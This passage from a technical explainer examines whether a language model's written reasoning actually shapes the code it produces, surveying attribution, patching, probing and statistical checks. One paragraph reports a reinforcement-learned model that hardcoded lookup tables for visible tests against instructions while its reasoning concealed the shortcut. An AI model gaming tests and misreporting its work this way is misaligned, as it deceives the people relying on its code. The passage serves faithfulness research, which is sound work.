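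Tokengeist prunes these graphs by keeping only links that score at least 85% of the highest score entering the same turn. In tests on held-out conversations, edge F1 was 72.9 when following only the strongest link per turn, and 49.0 when following three without this rule. In the table, the cut-off for L5 is 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, which keeps only S3. The cut-off for S3 is 0.51, which keeps S1 and drops the prompt. This leaves a single chain from S1 to S3 to L5, without the direct link or the route through L2.

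A small, informal demonstration used gradients to build a graph of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning about the capital of the state containing Dallas. After pruning, this graph also looked like an orderly train of thought. But pruning alone can make a graph look orderly, and the demonstration didn't test whether the links were right.

Tokengeist can't yet trace code to a plan in the same response, because it treats each turn as one unit. Tang and colleagues leave tracing within a turn to future work and note that it is unclear what recursion means for a fragment of a longer generated response.

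### How false paths arise

If the first link is wrong, the later links trace the wrong text. Suppose an attention score wrongly links L5 to S2 because the comma in S2 acts as a sink. The next link, from S2 to the prompt's request for `None`, is probably correct. The trace then leads to that request as the origin of the sort, and the correct second link makes the path more convincing. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, all three links in a path have a 73% chance of being right. At 70% per link, that chance falls to 34%.

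Scoring each link accurately matters more as paths get longer. With the weaker scorer AttnTrace, recursion raised Llama-3.1-8B's edge F1 on TauBench only from 14.7 to 20.2. Pan and colleagues report that formatting and connecting words can receive too much of FlashTrace's score, and a recursive pass would then trace the sources of those words.

Multiplying scores along a path can also give a step false credit, even when each link is correct. S3 may take the name `unique_vals` from S1 and pass the instruction "descending" to `reverse=True` in L5. If the two links score 0.6 and 0.9, S1 gets 0.54 of the credit for `reverse=True`, although it has nothing to do with the sort order. The product is valid only if S3 passes on the same information it received from S1. FlashTrace's word-level weights reduce this problem, but a single word's vector can also carry several kinds of information.

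Like integrated gradients, all of these methods work on text the model has already written, so they can't give the total effect. If S1 had asked for a sorted list without duplicates, the model might have left the sort out of S3 and L5, and the 0.60 from the table doesn't include that possibility.

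## Can a step match the code without having shaped it?

A reasoning step can match a line of code because both came from the same earlier source. If the prompt asks for `None`, the model could write S2 from that request and later return to the request, not S2, to write L3 and L4. The shared source can also be a preference inside the model. The prompt for `second_largest` doesn't mention sorting, but once the model has read it, the activations may already favour a descending sort. That preference could lead to "descending" in S3 and, separately, to `reverse=True` in L5, in which case S3 would describe the code correctly without having influenced it.

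### How a common cause misleads each method

Matching by name or by meaning can't detect a common cause, because both methods compare only the two texts. Suppose the model sorts in descending order in 95% of its plans and also in 95% of its programs, regardless of the plan. The plan and the program then agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of runs, although the plan has no influence on the program.

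The runs with an ascending plan are the informative ones. If the prompt is the same in every run, the activations computed from it are also the same, so they can't explain why the programs differ. Only the randomly drawn tokens vary. If ascending sorts were more common after ascending plans, the influence would have to pass through the text, either S3 or an earlier step. In this example, ascending sorts are equally rare after both kinds of plan.

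Attention weights mislead when the model attends to a step without depending on it. For example, the model might attend to "descending" in S3 when generating the comma in L5, even though it would give the comma a probability of 0.99 even without that word.

Activation patching measures real effects, but it can lead us to credit the wrong text when the patched position carries a decision made earlier. Suppose the second run has a different prompt, asking for the second smallest value, and its own plan and code. Copying that run's activation at the full stop after S3 into the first run might flip the sort in L5. The activation may contain information from both the new prompt and the new S3, so we can't tell which one caused the flip. The earlier patching example avoided this problem by changing only S3.

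### Decisions made before the text

For a preference to shape both the plan and the code, the model has to represent a choice before writing it down. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for such choices in code that Gemma-2-2B wrote. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a small number of active features. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it passes two tests:

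1. The later token is among those the feature promotes most strongly.
2. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

In one task, the model had to sort a list of tuples by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list, followed by `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature active just before the comma already promoted the token `1`. When that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the sort key. L5 involves the same choice between a comma and a bracket.

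In another task, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature that promoted `sort` was active before the first statement in the function body. When the feature was suppressed, the model wrote a program that never sorted the digits and failed its tests.

Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that the model had solved, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 got neither label. The method assigns neither label when the later token already appears in the prompt, or when suppression turns the output into nonsense.

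The second test is also weaker than it looks, because a single altered token can produce all three changes. Once a bracket replaces the comma, the sort key can't follow. The feature might only favour adding an argument. The study also doesn't show that plans and code have a common cause, because the model wrote its programs without a separate plan. If it had written one, the rule about tokens in the prompt would probably have excluded many of the most important words.

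Finding information about a future word in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to predict the rhyme at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the activations at the line break contained information about that rhyme before the model had written any of the second line.

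They then patched the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect at any layer, because the models kept using the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, the patch changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts the 95% confidence interval ran from 48% to 78%. If a probe found "sort" at the end of a programming prompt, researchers would likewise need a patching experiment to show that the activation there affected the code.

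A patched position can carry information from an earlier position. In Gemma-3-27B's early layers, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but from about layer 30, patching the line break changed it instead. An analyst who tested only the later layers would name the line break as the source, although the information came from the word before it.

The attention weights were misleading too. Three heads at the line break put 95% to 99% of their attention on the rhyme word, but patching all three at once changed almost nothing. When Ma and Rui patched the five heads with the highest weights, the rhyme changed in 46% of the samples. The first three may matter as part of that group, but the number of heads needed couldn't be determined from their weights alone.

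### Answers worked out along the way

An arithmetic experiment provides evidence against the idea that models form the solution before writing the steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models short chains of equations such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. The models wrote out the steps and then the answer. The researchers used linear probes to test when each variable's value first became readable in the activations. The table shows the highest accuracy that any probe reached for Qwen2.5-7B.

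| Variable | Calculations needed | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The model had clearly not computed A before it began to write. All nine models showed the same pattern on a two-step version of the task. By contrast, when a problem stated a value outright, such as B = 2, the probes read it with 100% accuracy before the written steps.

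Patching gave consistent results. Replacing activations in the written steps often changed the final answer, while replacing those in the problem had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B's result for B depended on the equation for B it had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the problem. The two runs used different problems, so an activation in the written steps could still contain information taken directly from the problem. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that activations carry mixed information.

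They conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation in these experiments, but they don't examine whether the model's state after reading the problem shapes the steps. They also chose problems that should require written reasoning. In earlier research they discuss, the activations at the end of the prompt already predicted a model's answers to sports questions, which the model could probably answer from general knowledge.

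Code involves both kinds of decision. A model can choose a descending sort without any calculation, so it could well make that choice before writing the plan. Working out an index that depends on several earlier choices is more like the arithmetic problems, so the written steps are more likely to matter. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, similarly describes a mixture of sequential steps, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation after the fact.

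### Steps that the answer doesn't depend on

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it appears useful but has almost no effect on the answer. To test a step, they shift its numbers by small random amounts, make the model answer immediately, and measure the change in the probability of its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes:

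score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205. The second test detects a contribution that is hard to see when the earlier steps are intact.

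Steps with scores of 0.005 or less counted as decorative. On the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy.

These percentages probably overstate how many steps have no influence. The model has to answer immediately after the altered step, which can make a sentence that chooses a method look decorative, as in the base-16 example. The question also stays the same, so a step that restates it may get a low score even if the model normally uses the restatement. Code would also need different edits, since shifting the numbers in S3 would change its index but not its sort direction.

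The same research gives another reason to be careful with attention weights. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a certain direction to the activations makes a model more likely to use a step it had ignored, and also increases attention to that step. But in a post on an earlier version of the work, they report that changing attention directly in one layer often had no noticeable effect. They suggest that attention alone doesn't determine whether the model uses a step.

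Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measure how far an answer bypasses the written reasoning. They run a model with and without reasoning, then copy activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning, one layer at a time. Let r be the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability, and let c be the fall when they patch the same number of random positions elsewhere. Then:

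mediation index = (r − c) / (r + c)

bypass = 1 − mediation index

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.2, both the index and the bypass are 0.5. The index is zero when c exceeds r or when both falls are very small.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the average index across layers was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger phi-4 and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. The corresponding bypass scores ranged from about 88% to 100%. On school math problems, the index tended to be higher for problems that needed more calculation. None of the tasks involved code.

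A model with a bypass score near 100% may still have used its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a model may read the reasoning in early layers and move the information to other positions, so patching the reasoning in later layers has no effect. Averaging over layers makes this problem worse. A 36-layer model with a perfect index of 1 in three layers and 0 in the rest would average only 0.083. The published results may also contain an error, because phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical figures in every column.

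### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

Code can also have a source that the reasoning never mentions. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models when their programs passed the tests shown in the prompt. The 4B model learned to pass nearly all of these tests, but its success rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Many of its programs were lookup tables that stored the answers to the visible tests. After standard training, the reasoning almost never mentioned this shortcut.

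In one example, the program had to check whether a small grid of symbols appeared inside a larger one. The prompt told the model not to hardcode the test inputs. Its reasoning listed unhandled cases, such as an empty list, and proposed comparing parts of the grid with a sliding window. The code instead compared its input with the eight visible test inputs and returned the stored answers.

Without a row for the prompt, an attribution table would list the reasoning as the source of the lookup table, which came from the prompt. A program like this might also check for an empty list. That check would match the reasoning and make the rest of the explanation seem more credible.

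Jia and colleagues describe such cases as failures of completeness. Reasoning is complete if the prompt provides no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known:

I(prompt; answer | reasoning) ≈ 0

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt still helps predict the answer. The reasoning in the grid example fails this test because the stored answers come from the prompt. But the test is too strict for ordinary plans, since a program may properly take its function name and parameters straight from the prompt.

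Jia and colleagues also changed the training method so that only the reasoning positions contributed directly to the model's parameter updates. The model still used lookup tables, but its reasoning now usually contained them too. This makes the shortcut easier to notice, but doesn't prove that the final code came from the reasoning. The model could have copied the table from its reasoning or rebuilt it from the tests in the prompt. In a separate arithmetic experiment, they distinguished these routes by changing a hint separately in the prompt and in the reasoning, but they report no such test for the code.

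### Explanations written after the code

An explanation written after a program can match it perfectly but can't have influenced it. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, 2025) trained models to write the code first and the reasoning afterwards. This order gave a relative improvement of 9.86% over the usual reasoning-first order, enough to raise a score of 50 to about 55.

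The explanations may have helped during training, when they could affect the model's parameters. In any single run, however, the model writes the explanation after the code, so the explanation can't have influenced the code. The result also shows that a model can write good code without first writing out its reasoning, so even when a plan comes first, the code may not have come from it.

The same problem arises when a chain of thought contains a draft of the code. In the Qwen3-32B run described at the start, the model kept reasoning after it drafted the function. Any later remarks about the function might explain decisions the model had already made, but an analyst who checked only that they came before the final program could wrongly conclude that they shaped it.

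### What an average gain shows

Reasoning can improve or worsen code generation, depending on the model. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to the Python problems in HumanEval, telling the model to think step by step. The table gives the percentage solved by several versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The instruct versions were trained further to follow instructions.

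| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 9.8 | 23.2 |
| 1.5B instruct | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| 7B instruct | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| 14B instruct | 84.1 | 86.6 |

Part of the 1.5B instruct model's drop in success rate came from a 512-token limit, which cut off 9.1% of its answers with the instruction and 1.2% without it. Among the answers that fit within the limit, the rate still fell from 66.7% without the instruction to 52.3% with it.

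Across six models, *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* found that structured plans improved the pass rate by 5–12% on average. A separate model, GPT-5-Mini, wrote these plans, so the coding model's own tendencies couldn't have produced both the plan and the program, though the prompt still could have. GPT-5-Mini's plans also worked better than plans a 7B model wrote with the same template, which suggests that the plans' content mattered.

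Even so, an average gain can't confirm that a particular step affected a particular line. If plans raise the number of solved tasks from 60 to 70 out of 100, they might have fixed 10 programs and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 15. The lack of a gain doesn't rule out an effect either. Replacing S3 with S3* could change L5 and L6 in every program and leave the pass rate the same.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

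If a provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, the summary and the code may match because both came from the hidden reasoning. The summary has no effect on the program if the model didn't read it while writing the code. It may still be accurate, but linking one of its sentences to a line of code assumes both that the sentence correctly reports part of the reasoning and that this part influenced the line.

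A user who sees only the summary can't check either claim directly. The model might compare S3 with S3* in its hidden reasoning and choose S3, while the summary contains only "sort the unique values and return the second largest". The summary would then omit the choice that explains `reverse=True`, and L5's sort direction would appear to have no source. A summary can also merge several steps into one sentence or present an abandoned idea as part of the final plan.

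Editing the summary doesn't show what the hidden reasoning contributed to the original program. A user could paste the summary into a new prompt, change "descending" to "ascending", and have the model write the program again. If the code changed, that would show only that the model follows the summary when given it as an instruction.

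## How can a proposed link be checked?

Different methods often identify different words as the source of the same code. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested twelve methods of scoring the words in a task description, using six models, including GPT-4. They took the five highest-scoring words from each method and compared them with the words that programmers had marked as essential in 1,138 Python tasks, on average 7 of about 30 words per task. They measured the overlap by F1, which is 100% for a perfect match. The table gives the results for five of the methods.

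| Model | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | Input times gradient | Deleting words | Substituting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder-1.3B | 41.5 | 35.6 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 44.3 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 9.0 | 28.6 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 47.1 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 30.3 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6.0 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 45.2 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 36.4 | 20.3 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 45.0 |

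For GPT-J, first-layer attention scored 6.0% and word substitution 45.2%. Five words picked at random would score roughly 20%, so first-layer attention did much worse than chance. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. Last-layer attention ranked highest of these five methods on CodeParrot and lowest on PolyCoder.

The two attention columns use weights computed while the model read the description, before it wrote any code, so they can't link a word to a particular line. These models are also old, and GPT-J solved only about 12% of the tasks.

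### Plausibility and influence

Comparing proposed links with the ones programmers choose measures how plausible the links look to a person, not whether the reasoning step influenced the code. A programmer would pick "descending" as the source of `reverse=True` even if the model writes `reverse=True` by default and would have written it even if the reasoning had said "ascending".

Kou and colleagues use the same numbers to conclude that the models attend to different words from programmers and to recommend the scoring methods that match programmers best. These two uses conflict, because if a model relies on different words, an accurate method should match the programmers less well.

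People's reactions to an explanation are no better as a test. Kou and colleagues showed 22 students highlighted task descriptions for eight programs written by CodeGen. The students rated the word-deletion method as closer to their attention than input times gradient (5.13 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale). Yet across the full set of tasks, the top ten words from input times gradient overlapped more with the programmers' labels (49.2% against 41.1%).

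In the study by Khati and colleagues, the tokens people picked to explain Python completions barely overlapped with those the search found. When the participants then saw the search's tokens, 53.6% agreed with them. So people may accept an explanation they would not have given themselves.

Asking the model is also unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on question answering with several documents and asked it which document's removal would change its decision the most. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions.

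In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) masked parts of bug reports and measured how much a code model's repair changed. They call this measure attention, although it doesn't use attention weights. On 100 reports, Qwen3-32B's 20 most influential phrases overlapped more with the phrases developers chose when the repair succeeded (an F1 of 0.19) than when it failed (0.08). This doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because clearer bug reports could explain both the overlap and the success.

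Ehsani and colleagues found that in 64 of their 319 bugs, masking any single part of the bug report left the repair unchanged. They label these cases "no-attention", but overdetermination would give the same result, because the model still had the faulty function and the rest of the report to work from.

### Unrelated plans as a baseline

A link score means little until the analyst knows what score an irrelevant step would get. One way to find out is to replace the plan with plans for other tasks, keep the code fixed and compute the scores again. Suppose S3 has an attention score of 0.12 for L5, and the last steps of 40 out of 99 unrelated plans score at least as high. The p-value, which estimates how often an irrelevant step would do this well, is:

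p = (1 + 40) / (1 + 99) = 0.41

S3's score would then be unremarkable for a step in that position. Shuffling the plan is a related check. If S1 and S3 swap places and S1 now gets the high score for L5 that S3 had, the score probably reflects position. But a shuffled plan may no longer make sense, since S3 would use `unique_vals` before S1 had defined it.

A score that beats unrelated plans may still reflect only a shared name, because those plans don't contain `unique_vals`. A plan with S3* is a stricter baseline because it keeps the names.

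### Paraphrases and repeated runs

A link from S3 to `reverse=True` should remain when the step is reworded as "from largest to smallest". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same rule to whole chains of thought, where corrupting the reasoning should change the answer but paraphrasing it should not. This check exposes links that depend on accidental wording, but not consistent errors, such as a high score for the full stop at the end of every version.

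Repeating a measurement with different random seeds helps check a link only if the measurement involves randomness, as when the model samples new code or a method removes random sets of steps. Attention weights and gradients for a fixed text are essentially the same on every run, so their agreement across seeds is no evidence for a link.

For sampled output, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) gives a permutation test. An analyst could use it to compare programs from S3 with programs from S3*:

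1. Convert the programs to embeddings and measure the distance between the two groups.
2. Mix the programs together, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the distance again.
3. Repeat this 500 times and find the share of random divisions with a distance at least as large as the original.

A small share means the edit changed the programs by more than sampling noise would. It doesn't show which line changed, and embeddings may barely change when `reverse=True` is added. Counting the programs that contain a descending sort is a more direct measure.

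### Random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar errors in research on neural networks. Its example is a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them predicted this better than chance.

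To apply this check to a link, the analyst gives the same prompt, plan and code to a copy of the model with random weights. If S3 is still the top source of L5, the score doesn't depend on anything the model learned. The random copy probably spreads its attention fairly evenly, so a score that adds up the attention over each step would still favour the longest step. Name matching would also give the same result with both models because it never uses the model.

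Passing this test is only weak evidence for a link. Attention sinks develop largely during training, so a copy of the network with random weights may not reproduce the false links they cause. The same paper suggests other comparisons, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.

### Planted choices and deletion tests

An analyst can test an attribution method by planting a randomly chosen step in the plan. A coin flip decides whether the plan contains S3 or S3*, so neither the prompt nor the model's preference can explain why the plans differ. If the sort direction in the code changes with the coin flip, the step influenced it, and a good method should link the step to `reverse=True` in L5. If the sort direction doesn't change with the coin flip, the method shouldn't report that link, however well the step and the code match.

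Many studies instead use deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring text and measure how far the target score falls. Walker and Ewetz report that their attribution graphs beat one-step scores in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. But every comparison relies on removing parts of the input, so any weakness in that test affects them all.

The main weakness of deletion is that it leaves unnatural text behind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind. Deletion often fails the second condition. Deleting a low-scoring step of similar length helps show how much a broken plan alone lowers the score. Replacing S3 with S3* avoids most of the problem.

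Tests that edit the reasoning can also disagree. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several of them with its own labels for whether a chain of thought was faithful. The table gives the agreement on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
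| Removing steps | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

A test that works fairly well on one model can therefore be close to useless on another.

### Too many possible links

A trace with 30 steps and a program with 40 lines have 1,200 possible links. If none of them is real and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 60 will look significant. If 20 are real and the method finds them all, it will report about 79 links, of which about 59 are false.

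The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each link needs a p-value below about 0.00004. Getting a p-value that low from the formula above would take at least 23,999 unrelated plans. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which p ≤ 0.05 × k/1,200, and accepts every link up to that rank. At rank 20, for example, the threshold is about 0.00083.

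*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) notes that this procedure controls the expected share of false discoveries, not the chance of making any. The paper also applies the correction separately to each research question. An analyst should decide in advance which tests belong to each question, because treating each line of code as its own question would weaken the correction.

Another approach needs far fewer plans. For each unrelated plan, the analyst records only the highest score in the table. With 99 plans, a link passes at the 5% level if no more than four of these maximum scores equal or exceed the link's own score. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which uses this approach to search for patterns in models' failures, warns that the guarantee needs extra conditions when some effects are real.

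*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) provides a real example of the problem. It prevented Qwen3-4B from writing each of 200 tokens in turn and tested the model's accuracy on mathematics and instruction following. Chance alone would give about 10 significant results on each benchmark, but there were only 7 on one and 3 on the other. No token was significant on both, and no result remained significant after either correction.

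All ten results were drops in accuracy, which the paper takes as evidence that some of the tokens matter, even if it can't identify which. It puts the probability of such a one-sided result at about 0.002. But that calculation treats the results as independent, and results on the same benchmark share problems and a baseline accuracy. If that baseline were high by chance, many tokens would look important at once.

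The 12 tokens of L5 share the same plan and most of the same code, so if they all have high scores for S3, those scores aren't 12 separate pieces of evidence. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) handles a similar overlap between attention heads by shuffling labels only within each layer. For links, the safest approach is to count each sampled program once.

Retesting the proposed links also removes most of the false ones, as long as the test uses programs that weren't used to find the links. If all 79 links go through an independent test with a 5% false-positive rate, only about 3 of the 59 false ones should remain.

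### A procedure for the running example

For `second_largest`, the checks fit together like this:

1. State the claim. For L5, it might be that this model sorts in descending order because the plan contains S3 instead of S3*. This is a claim about dependence and total effect.
2. Propose links with cheap methods, such as name matching, a language model judge or attention. Include a row for the prompt, and drop the links that don't beat unrelated plans. If the links come from attribution patching, check the estimates that its reliability score flags.
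3. Choose the links that matter most for editing. Add a few pairs that no method proposed, to see how often the cheap methods miss a real link.
4. Write a valid alternative and a paraphrase for each chosen step, and generate 50 programs from every version of the plan.
5. Compare the relevant part of each program, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Report the result for every line, including lines with no link.

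With invented counts, the report might look like this:

| Code | Edit | Original plan | Edited plan | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | None | – | – | No link to the plan; the prompt supplies the content |
| `set` in L2 | S1 calls for a loop that skips repeats | 48 of 50 | 9 of 50 | Depends on S1 (total effect) |
| L3 and L4 | S2 deleted | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Correspond to S2; no dependence found |
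| `reverse=True` in L5 | S3 replaced with S3* | 47 of 50 | 6 of 50 | Depends on S3 (total effect) |
| `[1]` in L6 | S3 replaced with S3* | 47 of 50 | 7 of 50 | Depends on S3 (total effect) |
| `ordered` in L5 | None | – | – | No source found |

The counts show how many programs kept the original choice. If 46 of 50 programs still sorted in descending order after a paraphrase of S3, the new wording alone couldn't explain the fall to 6.

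S2 may still have a small effect, because with one exception in 50 programs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 11%. The prompt's request for `None` could also hide S2's influence. The result for L6 includes any effect that passes through L5.

### The missing benchmark

No public benchmark seems to provide plans and programs with known links between them. The nearest work measures other things:

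- *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives planning and coding to separate models on 392 Python tasks, but scores only whether the programs work.
- *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) inserts print statements into programs and trains models to predict what they show. This ties reasoning to the program's behaviour when it runs, not to the plan behind it.
- *MutaGReP* (2025) matches plan steps to functions and other named parts of a codebase by comparing descriptions of their purpose. These matches show correspondence, not influence.

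A useful benchmark would contain tasks with several valid solutions and a prompt that doesn't favour any of them. Each plan would include randomly assigned choices, such as S3 or S3*, and the benchmark would mark where each choice should appear in the code. It would also need difficult cases, including steps that repeat the prompt, steps that share names with unrelated lines, and early choices that affect the code only through later steps.

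A benchmark couldn't use the same answer key for every model, because one model may follow a step in the plan that another ignores. Researchers would need each model to generate programs from every version of the plan to establish which links are real for that model. They should also test plans that the model wrote itself, as well as plans supplied to it.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) offers a suitable way to score the results. It gives models pieces of information that each point to a particular answer, then checks whether the models correctly report which pieces influenced them. The omission rate is the share of real influences that the model fails to report, and the false-attribution rate is the share of pieces with no influence that the model reports as influences.

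A benchmark for links should also give the share of reported links that are real. In a table of 1,200 pairs with 40 real links, a method that finds every real link but has a false-attribution rate of 5% would report 98 links, 58 of them false.
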